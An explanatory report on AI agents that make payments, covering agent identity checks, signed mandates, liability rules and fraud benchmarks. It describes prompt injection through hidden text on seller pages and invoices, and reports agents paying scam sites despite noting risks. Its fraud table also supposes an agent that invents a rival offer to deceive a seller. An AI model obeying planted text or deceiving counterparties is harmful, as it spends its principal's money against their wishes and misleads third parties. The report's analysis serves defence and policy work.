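A bank can use a signature scheme to check certain facts about an agent. "Know your agent" (KYA) proposals set out which facts to ask for, and the Mills review for the UK regulator has called for an agent ID. Gong divides KYA into five checks, which the design firm could answer as follows.

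| Check | What a bank or seller asks | The design firm's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it? | The firm, in both cases |
| Capability | Which model and tools does it use, and what can it do with them? | A rented AI model that can buy online, sign transfers from the wallet and draw on the credit line |
| Authority | What may it do? | Buy images, fonts and computing time, up to $500 per payment and $2,000 per month |
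| Provenance | What links a payment to an instruction? | The mandate, the order, the model version and the seller's receipt |
| Recourse | Who can stop the agent or dispute a payment? | A named employee who can withdraw its key |

Gong separates capability from authority because an agent can often do more than its principal has permitted. For example, the agent can draw on the credit line, but a mandate to buy fonts does not obviously permit it to borrow. AP2's payment limits cover payees, amounts, payment methods and dates, but a transfer from the lender into the firm's own wallet is not a purchase. AP2 does let others define new kinds of mandate, so a lender could ask for one that covers borrowing.

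The firm would supply most of these answers itself. A bank can confirm who owns the firm and test a signature, but it would have trouble verifying which model the agent runs or what instructions it has. Gong also wants the checks to continue after approval, since an agent may later gain new tools or deal with new sellers.

*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes a live pilot of agent authentication by Visa and two business-payment companies, BILL and Billtrust. An agent starts to pay an invoice that the buyer has approved. Billtrust authenticates the agent through Visa's protocol, and BILL then completes the payment.

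The other pilot Daly covers involves Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, and the card company Hyundai Card. Hyundai Card's agent managed the euros in a Frankfurt deposit account and could request currency trades when the account needed them. Kinexys verified the agent and compared each request with a signed mandate that Hyundai Card owned and managed. An agent on the Kinexys side could then carry out the trade, refer it to a person or refuse it. The first phase, now complete, involved one agent on each side. Later phases will have one agent deal with several.

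Daly gives no figures on payments made, requests refused or errors for either pilot. Both pilots also ran in favourable conditions, with established companies and either an approved invoice or a known bank. An online shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent has much less information to rely on.

The pilots could still help prevent false alarms. Lev Brodsky, chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub, told Daly that fraud filters may flag a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, even though this is routine for an agent. A filter that recognised the agent's signature could let the purchase through. Brodsky expects that, until payment and anti-fraud systems include such checks, agents will be limited to payments a human has approved in advance.

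### Agents that hire other agents

The firm's purchasing agent might pass some of its work to other agents, such as one that finds fonts and another that rents computing time. A seller who deals with the font agent needs to trace its authority back through the purchasing agent to the firm. OAuth handles one step of delegation well. For longer chains, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along the way verify the whole chain. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between shopping agents.

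Under the accepted principle, each step may narrow the authority but never widen it. If the purchasing agent may spend $500 on a font, it can give the font agent a limit of $300 but not $600. Software can easily compare two dollar amounts, but the comparison is harder when one mandate permits "fonts" and the next permits "typefaces and related design assets", because the services have no shared vocabulary for deciding which is narrower.

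Narrowing each step does not protect a budget either. The purchasing agent could hire three agents and give each a monthly limit of $1,500. Each limit is below the firm's $2,000, but together they allow $4,500. Somebody has to track the whole group's spending, or the purchasing agent has to divide the $2,000 among them in advance. Dividing it is easier to check, but one agent may then run out of money while another has plenty left.

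Two drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, include mandates for such chains. *AAP* (2026) lets an agent pass one of its permissions to another agent through a signed statement. *PAP* (2026) starts with a person's root mandate, under which a coordinating agent works with others that have delegated mandates. Individuals wrote both drafts, and neither is an IETF standard.

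### Changes after approval

A mandate identifies an agent by its key, which stays the same when the model behind it changes. If the firm approves its agent in March and the AI company updates the model in April, every signature check still passes, though the agent may now prefer different sellers or be easier to trick. Gong adds that new prompts, tools or stored memories can also change what an agent does. Otsuka and colleagues describe the general problem as checking the container and not its content, because a certificate can prove which program is connecting but not how its model will behave.

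One proposal would put a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model makes the document invalid. This would catch the April update. But the firm rents its model and probably cannot compute the hash itself, so it would depend on the AI company to report the change. The firm would also have to approve the agent again after every harmless fix. Even an unchanged model can respond differently to the same input. For an agent with small limits, it seems more practical to retest after major updates and rely on the spending cap to limit the remaining risk.

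If a firm discovers a problem partway through a mandate, such as a copied agent key, every company that accepts the mandate needs to know that the firm has revoked it. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol* argues that version 0.1 of AP2 handled this badly because payment processors relied on fixed lists of approved agents, and removing an agent required a manual update for each processor. BIAN, a banking standards group, offers its own protocol as the remedy, so it has a reason to stress the problem. IETF's *Agent Identity Protocol*, another individual draft, combines short-lived credentials with a live check for revocation before sensitive operations. The AAP draft sets a maximum time for news of a revocation to reach other organisations.

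When a budget is enforced, a thief can take only what remains of it, however late the revocation arrives. The firm would therefore gain more from a cap in the wallet's code than from faster revocation. A live check before every payment would reduce the loss further, but it is hard to justify for a database query that costs a cent.

### Valid mandates and bad purchases

An attacker who plants hidden text on an approved seller's page might get the agent to buy four copies of a $480 font licence that the firm doesn't need. Every check passes because the agent's key is genuine, the seller is on the list, and the $1,920 total is within the budget. Security researchers call an agent a "confused deputy" when an outsider directs how it uses its real authority.

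A tighter mandate would help. AP2 lets the firm list the items and quantities it will accept, so a mandate for one copy would block an order for four. But a firm that can list every item in advance has less need for an agent to choose them. Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a seller can also call the customer back to confirm a purchase. This helps when an honest seller is unsure what the customer wants, but a seller that planted the text would not ask for confirmation. Gong would have the firm's own system refer new sellers and unusual amounts to a person, which does not depend on the seller's honesty. However, four ordinary-looking payments to an approved seller might still not trigger a referral.

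A mandate can also be technically valid without being legally valid. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not whether the authority behind it was validly granted or who is legally responsible. If an intern at the design firm approves a $2,000 mandate, the signature will be correct even if the firm never allowed interns to approve spending. A criminal who approves a mandate to move stolen money can also produce a correct signature.

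### How much each party should see

A complete log makes it easier to trace a bad payment, but it also records the firm's suppliers, prices and projects. For a traveller with a personal assistant, it could show where she goes and what she buys. AP2 reduces this exposure by dividing the information among the companies involved. The payment provider doesn't need to see which fonts the firm bought, and the agent must show each company only the limits relevant to its check. If the firm has approved thirty sellers, the font seller sees only its own name on the list.

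The PAP draft is stricter. Its receipts record which kinds of information an agent disclosed, such as an address, but never the information itself. A leaked receipt would reveal little, but an investigator looking for the address would have to get it elsewhere.

An agent could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It could prove that a payment met the firm's policy without disclosing the policy, or that it had a valid credential without letting sellers link its visits. Gong regards the use for policy checks as a specialised technique for now. Unlinkable credentials are hard to combine with the way AP2 enforces a monthly budget, because the checker has to know that all five $480 payments came under the same mandate before it can refuse the fifth.

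A company that has already verified the firm, such as its bank or card company, is best placed to hold that knowledge. Sellers need only proof that the current payment is within the limits. Gong suggests a similar division for the full record, which the firm should be able to reconstruct and show to auditors or supervisors without making it public.

This division is harder to maintain on a public blockchain. Once the font seller connects the wallet to the design firm, the seller can look up the wallet's other payments and may recognise some of the recipients. A public registry entry that named both the firm and the wallet would let the firm's competitors do the same.

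## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

A signed mandate can show how much an agent had permission to spend. When the agent spends more, payment law initially assigns the loss based mainly on whether the customer authorised the payment. Her bank or card issuer usually has to refund a payment she didn't authorise, but if she authorised it, she has to recover the money herself from the seller or whoever else was at fault.

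Suppose a student tells a shopping agent to buy a laptop for up to $400, and it pays $1,400. She authorised a purchase, but not this one. The payment could have gone wrong in several ways:

- The agent misread her request and bought an expensive laptop from an honest shop.
- Hidden text on a fake shop's page deceived the agent, and no laptop ever arrives.
- A thief copied the payment credentials from the agent and bought a laptop for himself.
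- A real shop advertised a $1,000 rebate that doesn't exist, so the agent took the price to be $400.

### Debit cards and the access a customer gives away

In the United States, Regulation E covers the student's debit card. Under section 1005.2(m), a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The student loses at most $50 to a thief who uses her stolen card if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. If she waits longer, the limit rises to $500. If a theft appears on her statement and she does not report it within 60 days, she can lose whatever the thief takes after the 60 days.

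Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, so they apply even if the student wrote her PIN on the card. In a lawsuit, the bank has to prove that she authorised the payment.

However, the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access. The regulation's official commentary applies this to a relative or co-worker who goes beyond their instructions. The consumer is liable for everything such a person spends until she tells the bank that that person's transfers are no longer authorised. For example, the bank owes no refund if someone lends a friend a card to buy a sandwich and the friend buys a Tesla, a case quoted in *AI in banking*, a blog by the software vendor Backbase.

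The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes in the same way. If the student gave her agent the debit card number, the $1,400 laptop purchase looks a lot like the Tesla case. She also has the laptop, which a bank could treat as a benefit.

A customer remains liable for her agent's payments until she notifies the bank, even if she has already told the agent to stop. If she withdraws the agent's permission on Monday but doesn't call the bank until Wednesday, she probably bears the cost of a payment the agent makes on Tuesday.

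### Whether software is a "person"

Regulation E and Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, both define a person as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. The student could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because she gave her card details to software and not to a "person". But under the main definition, a transfer is unauthorised only if a "person" other than the consumer initiated it. If nobody else did, the bank can say that she initiated it herself with a tool.

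The agent's supplier fits the definition more easily because a company counts as a person. If the supplier runs the agent on its own servers and submits the payment, it has arguably initiated the transfer. But the student gave the supplier her card details, so the exclusion applies and this argument doesn't help her much. For a simple misreading, she probably bears the loss on either view.

The student has a better argument when a fraudster deceives her agent, because the fraudster is a person who has no authority and never received her card. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if it comes from someone who obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. She could argue that the fraudster initiated the payment by taking control of her agent. The bank could reply that the fraudster never had the card details and that the agent she chose made the payment.

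As of November, no court or regulator had ruled on whether an agent counts as someone with authorised access, according to *Bankerna*, a Swedish news article on the US banks (Colliander, 2026). Klungness and colleagues write that Regulation E also does not settle what happens when an agent violates the consumer's instructions.

A signed mandate might strengthen the student's case. If her bank received one with a $400 limit before making the payment, she could argue that she had told it larger payments were not authorised. This would fit the purpose of the notice rule, but the rule refers to withdrawing a person's access, not limiting it. Klungness and colleagues also note that nobody has tested signed mandates in court.

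### Credit cards

Section 1026.12 of Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability to $50 when someone uses her credit card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and she receives no benefit. Actual authority is permission she gave. Implied authority covers what reasonably goes with that permission, such as paying for delivery. Apparent authority exists when her own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that she gave permission. State law determines whether any of these exists.

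The student may owe nothing if a thief orders online using only the details printed on the card. In that case the issuer has provided no means of identifying the user, which is one of the conditions for charging her even $50.

Apparent authority makes it easier for the issuer to hold the cardholder liable for her own agent's purchases. She set up the agent and gave it valid card details, and the shop could not have known about the $400 limit. The commentary on Regulation Z also makes a cardholder liable when someone she gave the card to exceeds her instructions.

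But a credit card gives her stronger rights in disputes about the goods. She can dispute a charge for a laptop that never arrived as a billing error, even if she authorised the payment. If the shop misled her agent, she can raise her complaint against the issuer and refuse to pay the disputed amount she still owes. To do this, she must first try to settle with the shop, and the purchase must exceed $50 and have taken place in her state or within 100 miles of her home. The location rule is awkward to apply to online shopping.

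Card networks go further than the law requires. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, they have removed cardholders' remaining liability for unauthorised payments and added chargeback rights, which let a card issuer take a disputed payment back from the merchant's side. Merchants' card fees pay for this. A debit card holder may therefore get her money back from a fake shop even though Regulation E gives her no claim over undelivered goods. Zero liability does not cover an agent's misreading, because it applies only to unauthorised payments.

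Regulation E doesn't cover the business account of the design firm from earlier sections. For many bank transfers, state commercial law lets the bank treat an order as the firm's own if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The $50 limit on liability for unauthorized credit card use covers business cards, unless the issuer provides at least ten cards for the company's employees and the contract sets other terms. A firm with one credit card for its agent can therefore have better legal protection against a thief than it would with a debit card.

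### Consent and refunds in the UK and EU

In the UK and EU, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If someone used the payer's lost or stolen credentials, she may bear up to £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU, or all of it if she was grossly negligent with them. The bank has to prove that she consented, and a record that someone used her credentials is not necessarily enough.

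Strong customer authentication is meant to prevent such disputes. The bank checks at least two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the bank must also tie her approval to the exact amount and payee. If the agent sets up a £1,400 transfer, the student's banking app should show her that figure before she approves it. This gives her a good chance of spotting the error, but if she approves the transfer, she can hardly say afterwards that she did not consent.

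This works less well for an agent that buys things while she sleeps. She could give the agent her password and access to her phone, but the bank may then call her grossly negligent. She could instead approve a standing permission once and let the shop or agent platform collect later payments by card. UK and EU law gives payers eight weeks to claim a refund of a payment initiated through the payee if the authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. A £1,400 charge under a £400 permission seems likely to qualify, although the rule's drafters had hotel and car-hire bills in mind.

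The UK also protects people tricked by fraudsters into approving a payment. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities for such transfers between UK accounts, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank may deduct an excess of up to £100 and refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally.

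The scheme covers consumers whom fraudsters deceive into paying. If the hidden text on the fake shop's page deceived only the agent, a bank could argue that nobody deceived the student. That argument is weaker if the agent showed her a false description of the purchase and she approved it. It would be odd for her to lose protection only because the fraudster reached her through software, but the Payment Systems Regulator wrote the scheme with human victims in mind.

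The EU has no general scheme like this. Negotiators for the European Parliament and member states provisionally agreed a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, but banks do not have to apply it yet. The regulation would require banks to refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank, and would treat a payment that a fraudster initiates or alters as unauthorised. That wording could cover an attacker who diverts an agent, and is more helpful to the student than Regulation E's.

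Who bears the loss also depends on the supplier's legal status. In both the UK and the EU, if a licensed payment-initiation company sends an unauthorised order to the student's bank, the bank refunds her first and then recovers the money from that company if it was responsible. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the UK regulator's expectations for firms and technology providers that offer agents. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), it mainly concerns agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest. Firms must work out which of these activities need a licence. The refund process gives a clear role to a supplier that obtains one, but not to a supplier that simply logs in with the student's password.

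### The laptop case

The table shows who probably bears the loss before anyone sues. Bank transfer amounts are in pounds, and the stablecoins come from a self-custodial wallet.

| What went wrong | US debit card | US credit card | UK bank transfer | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the request | The student, unless the shop accepts a return | The student, unless the shop accepts a return | The student if she approved the transfer, but she can usually return the laptop | The student, unless the shop accepts a return |
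| A fake shop deceived the agent | Unsettled in law, but a chargeback may recover $1,400 | The issuer or the merchant's side, if she disputes the missing delivery in time | The two banks, less an excess of up to £100, if the scheme covers a deceived agent | The student loses $1,400 |
| A thief stole the credentials | The bank bears at least $1,350 if she reports it promptly | The issuer bears at least $1,350 and often all $1,400 | The bank bears at least £1,365, unless she was grossly negligent | The student loses $1,400, and perhaps the rest of the wallet |
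| The shop advertised a false rebate | The student, unless a chargeback succeeds | The student can withhold a disputed amount she hasn't paid, if she meets the conditions | The student, who must pursue the shop | The student, who must pursue the shop |

The student is worst off with stablecoins, because no payment firm has to refund her. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed interpreting Regulation E to cover some stablecoin accounts, but withdrew the proposal that May. Some issuers can freeze stolen coins, but this doesn't oblige them to compensate anyone. A $400 cap in the wallet's code would have stopped the $1,400 payment to the shop.

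An agent's choice of payment method can change its owner's rights. The Consumer Bankers Association expects that agents looking for lower prices may send payments over newer networks with lower fees and weaker protections. If a shop offers the laptop for $1,390 in stablecoins or $1,400 by credit card, an agent told to minimise the price would save $10 but give up the right to dispute the charge if the laptop never arrives. The student can avoid this by restricting the payment methods in her mandate, provided she knows that their protections differ.

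### Bank terms that put the loss on the customer

In the autumn of 2026, large US banks blocked agents, disclaimed responsibility for them, or did both. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks had detected outside agents in customers' accounts, often using passwords that customers had shared against the bank's terms.

Citi does not allow outside agents to log in or make transactions (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America is limiting their access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments they authorise, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Liability may not be the only motive, since Albu also reports that banks have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would raise the banks' funding costs.

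The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May already made customers responsible for people they appointed to use their accounts. It treated every transaction by such a person as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this. Since 24 November, a new section has applied similar terms to AI agents. The bank now treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you", as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026). PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) also covers the change.

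Colliander explains that customers must also withdraw an agent's access in time, keep proof of this, and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible until they notify the bank. A spokesperson said the bank cannot always see when a customer withdraws permission outside its systems. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove she told the agent to stop but it carries on.

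Regulation E is reasonably clear about US consumer accounts. Once a customer tells her bank that the agent's transfers are no longer authorised, later transfers by the agent are no longer excluded from the definition of unauthorised transfers, and the bank cannot require extra proof before refunding her. If she told only the agent's supplier, she may still be liable.

Other banks made similar changes. Under JPMorgan Chase's terms of 27 October, a customer who gives an outside AI system access to her account accepts all the risks and losses. PNC also changed its terms, and Citizens emailed its customers to the same effect. At Citi, the customer is responsible even if someone hacks the AI tool or it leaks her login details. These terms do not cover Citi's own agents.

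A consumer cannot sign away her rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and no contract can raise her liability above Regulation E's limits. Colliander notes that the Wells Fargo and JPMorgan terms apply only as far as the law allows. The hacking term therefore looks weak against a consumer. She never gave access to a thief who steals her password from an AI tool, and her carelessness in trusting the tool does not increase her liability. The terms have more force when the agent misreads a request, because the law probably makes her bear that loss anyway. They also matter for business accounts.

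Terms that a court would not enforce can still affect what customers do. A student who reads that she is responsible for everything her agent does may never ask for the refund she is owed. If she asks and Wells Fargo refuses, its agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and bars class actions. Few people would hire a lawyer over $1,400, although a consumer who wins under the Act can recover her legal fees.

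In December 2026, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* covered reports that regulators were looking into whether banks' policies on AI agents were unfair to customers. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents' transactions to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

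### Claims against the supplier, the developer and the shop

If a human assistant had spent $1,400 against instructions, the student could have claimed the extra money from him, but because an agent spent it, she has to find a company that was at fault and claim the money from that company.

The student's most obvious claim is against the agent's supplier, since a supplier usually has a contract with its user. In the UK, a trader must provide a service to a consumer with reasonable care and skill, and cannot exclude that duty in its terms. If the agent ignored a clear £400 limit, that would be strong evidence of a breach, because ordinary code can check a payment against the limit before sending it. The supplier is harder to blame if someone deceived the agent. If the attack was new and the supplier had taken sensible precautions, it may have met its duty even though the student lost £1,400.

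American suppliers can more freely limit their liability by contract, and many software terms cap it at roughly what the customer paid for the service. If the student pays $20 a month, even a successful claim might recover only part of her loss. State law against unfair or deceptive practices could help her if the supplier advertised a spending limit that did not work.

Regulation E may also apply to the supplier directly. A company that doesn't hold the student's account can still have a bank's duties if it issues her a card or code for accessing that account and has no agreement with the bank about doing so. Most of the refund duties then fall on the supplier. A supplier whose agent only uses her existing debit card number would probably not meet this test.

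The student would find it harder to claim against the developer of the underlying AI model when the developer is a separate company from the supplier. The developer has no contract with the student, and courts in the United States and England are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses between strangers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, not for an overpriced purchase. The supplier is more likely than the student to have a claim against the developer, and the contract between the two companies will determine how much that claim is worth.

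The student's claim against the shop depends on what the shop did. Electronic-transactions laws in nearly every US state let software form a binding contract for its user even if no human reviewed the purchase. An honest shop that delivered the laptop can normally keep the $1,400, unless it had reason to know of the mistake or its policy allows returns. A UK or EU consumer can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. For a simple misreading, this right would help the student more than any payment rule, because she would get the price back and may lose only the return postage.

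A shop that advertises a false rebate to an AI agent is liable for misrepresentation in much the same way as if a human had read the offer. The shop also cannot easily escape liability by blaming its own software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misstated the rules on bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

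Some suppliers may find it easier to promise to cover losses than to argue about fault. Ant International's promise to do so for its agents would spare its business customers most of these claims. A guarantee like this gives the supplier a reason to test its agent properly, provided the supplier has enough money to pay.

### What banks and consumer groups want

The Consumer Bankers Association considers immediate changes to US law unlikely and perhaps unnecessary. It suggests that the industry develop private network rules covering developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks, much as card networks did for card payments. Its members have reason to want the other companies included, because customers will tend to call their bank when an agent's purchase goes wrong, and the association expects those calls to increase with the number of payments.

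UK Finance, which represents British banks and payment firms, has long argued that technology and telecoms companies should share the cost of refunding scam victims, because many scams begin on their services. It was referring to social media and phone networks, but the case for including an agent's supplier is stronger, because the supplier's software sends the money, while a social network only carries the fraudster's advertisement.

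Consumer groups have mostly asked for broader refund rights. The National Consumer Law Center supported a 2024 US bill that would have extended the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to people whom fraudsters trick into paying. In the UK, the consumer group Which? supported compulsory reimbursement and criticised the cut to the planned limit from £415,000 to £85,000. Such rights could protect the student from the fake shop if they covered a deceived agent, but they would not help if the agent misread something without being deceived.

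The supplier seems the best party to bear the loss from a misreading. It can test the agent and enforce the $400 limit, while the student cannot inspect the software and her bank may never see her instructions. Private network rules could assign the loss to the supplier without new legislation. But they would bind only companies that join the network, and a seller that takes stablecoins directly from the agent's wallet does not need to join.

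## Fraud against agents and fraud by agents

Refund rules treat a payment made by a thief differently from a customer's payment to a dishonest shop, so the kind of fraud matters. "AI agent fraud" can mean four things, which the table illustrates with purchases like the design firm's.

| What happens | Example | Who is harmed | What a bank sees | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal deceives an honest agent | A fake font shop takes $480 and delivers nothing | The firm, unless somebody refunds it | A normal payment, perhaps to a new payee | Checks on the payee and the price before payment |
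| A criminal takes over an agent or its credentials | A thief uses the agent's card details for himself | The firm or its card issuer | Valid credentials, but perhaps unusual amounts or payees | Narrow permissions, spending caps and fast revocation |
| A person uses an agent to defraud others | A swindler's agent sells non-existent fonts to hundreds of studios | The studios | Willing customers at the studios' banks, and many strangers paying one account at the swindler's bank | Identity checks and monitoring on the receiving account |
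| An agent with a lawful task deceives on its own | The firm's agent invents a rival offer to get a discount | The font seller | A normal payment for a slightly smaller amount | Testing before use, and a log of what the agent tells others |

The distinction between deceiving an agent and taking it over is not always clear. A fake shop that lies about the fonts it sells deceives the agent, and a thief who copies the agent's credentials takes it over. Prompt injection falls between the two, because the hidden text may state a false fact or give the agent a command. The bank sees the same payment whether the agent was deceived or taken over.

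Mao and colleagues classify attacks by the part of the system they affect, not by who is dishonest. Their five categories are agent integrity, transaction authorisation, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. They also describe 12 routes by which a failure in one part of a system causes harm in another without triggering the second part's defences. For example, false text misleads the model, and the wallet then correctly signs a transfer that its owner never wanted. Mao and colleagues mark three routes as more speculative because few direct demonstrations support them. The survey is useful as a list of what to protect, but it doesn't estimate how often each attack happens.

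### Experiments with dishonest sellers

In 2025, Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which every buyer and seller was an AI agent (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, *Magentic Marketplace*). They tested it with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional. The customers' agents ordered Mexican food or hired contractors. In one set of tests, a seller added false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or hidden commands to its description, and the researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to that seller.

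Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick, but hidden commands often captured all the payments from GPT-4o and two small open models. These models are now more than a year old, and the agents' tendency to accept the first offer may be the more lasting finding. They did so in 60% to 100% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some tests. A dishonest seller could therefore win Sonnet 4.5's business by replying first, without using any of those tricks.

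*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 newer models on 80 payment tasks each. The sellers were simulated, but the agents paid them in real stablecoins through x402. Nine models fell for a seller's trap at least once. Agents paid in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought. They also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the listed price.

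The choice of model made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers, while the cheaper GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it received, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Ordinary code could catch the two common traps, repeat charges and wrong prices, by comparing each request with past receipts and the price list.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that models "waste" between $21.0 and $70.8 of every $100, but this is not a fraud loss rate. Half of the $100 is spent on research questions, and that spending counts as partly wasted if the answer is incomplete. For Claude Fable 5.2, which had the lowest figure, more than $19 of the $21 was the cost of running the model on those questions. Sonnet 5.5 failed one payment task because it paid a charge of a tenth of a cent twice. It spent $0.013 in total. Opus 5.5 refused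 the repeat charge, bought the same information elsewhere for a cent and passed, spending $0.022 in total. The researchers work for BlockRun and tested the models through its service.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of agents on scams originally aimed at people. The researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops and investment schemes, so that agents could use them without sending real money. Before the final step, each site showed a warning sign, such as a rental deposit that would not count towards the rent. Agents running on six models received ordinary requests, such as booking a rental. The researchers counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step.

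Agents went ahead with the scam in 492 of 2,262 runs, or about 22%. The rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They went ahead in 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a wallet.

In 45% of the runs in which an agent was deceived, it mentioned a specific risk but went ahead anyway. Agents that gave a reason usually cited the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as approval for an unexpected fee. Simple mandates are prone to this misreading. The design firm's $500 limit is meant to cap a purchase, but an agent may read it as consent to any charge below $500. A mandate that also names the permitted payees and types of charge is harder to misread this way.

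When Wu and colleagues asked the agents directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites. A one-sentence warning in the user's request prevented most of the deception, lowering its rate by 24 percentage points across the three models tested. It also lowered the task completion rate on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling agents that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

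Real losses could be higher than these rates suggest, because many real scam sites show no warning sign until the goods fail to arrive. They could also be lower, because most of the six models are cheaper versions and a stronger model might do better. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which had models run simulated businesses for a year, found similar results for company purchasing, where the median model placed orders with 22% of the fraudulent suppliers it approached.

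### RUSI's argument that the agent becomes the party deceived

Fraudsters will increasingly target the agent instead of its owner, according to Arzu Abbasova's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Abbasova reasons that people who let AI make a judgement for them also rely on it to spot a scam, so a fraudster needs to fool only the software.

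Abbasova's real example is Russell & Bromley, a British shoe brand that went into administration in January 2026. After Next bought the brand and its website closed, fraudsters set up copies of the site. ChatGPT recommended some of the fake sites to shoppers, according to a June report by the scam-checking service Ask Silver. Shoppers would still see the fake site and decide whether to pay, so the fraudsters had to fool them as well as the chatbot.

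Abbasova also describes a hypothetical small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays. This fits RUSI's argument much better because no human saw the false details or approved the payment. The owner's right to a refund is also unclear.

The business could prevent this particular loss by storing each supplier's bank details in its payment software and blocking any change until an employee has phoned the supplier. This works even if the model fails to detect the trick. Abbasova similarly distinguishes between letting an agent pay known suppliers at verified bank details and letting it choose whom to pay. RUSI's concern is most serious for agents that look for new sellers, because the business has no stored details to compare.

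The experiments support RUSI's claim that fraudsters can fool agents, but they don't show that agents are easier to fool than people, because Wu and colleagues had no human participants for comparison. Their scam sites were copies of sites designed for people, and fraudsters may do better with sites designed for agents. A trick that works on one agent may work on thousands of others that use the same model, whereas a con artist usually has to persuade people one at a time. But the model's developer can protect all those agents with a single update.

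UK banking apps commonly warn customers when a payee's name doesn't match the account. If an agent makes the payment, it may be the only reader of that warning, so banks may need to rethink these warnings. The *ScamWorld* results suggest that an agent might heed one, although the warning in that experiment came from the user, not a bank.

Fraudsters still have far more people than agents to target. Abbasova reports that the department store John Lewis puts AI agents' share of searches, not purchases, at 2.5%, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

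### Hijacked tools and the Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion from the crypto exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises Binance's account. In June, an engineer downloaded malware while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance found the malware and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's team.

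In September they got into another engineer's computer through a fake job interview. By 20 October they had begun using it to take over two more computers, and by 29 October they were in the company's wallet systems. They then used stolen credentials and Binance's internal signing service to send the first transfers, worth almost $400 million. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left while the company was investigating.

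Binance's own systems had approved the first transfers, and the company was alerted by their size. Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion. Binance said it lost valuable time working out how to revoke access during the attack. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the company said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October. The loss therefore seems to have fallen mainly on Binance and not its customers. US agencies blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied involvement.

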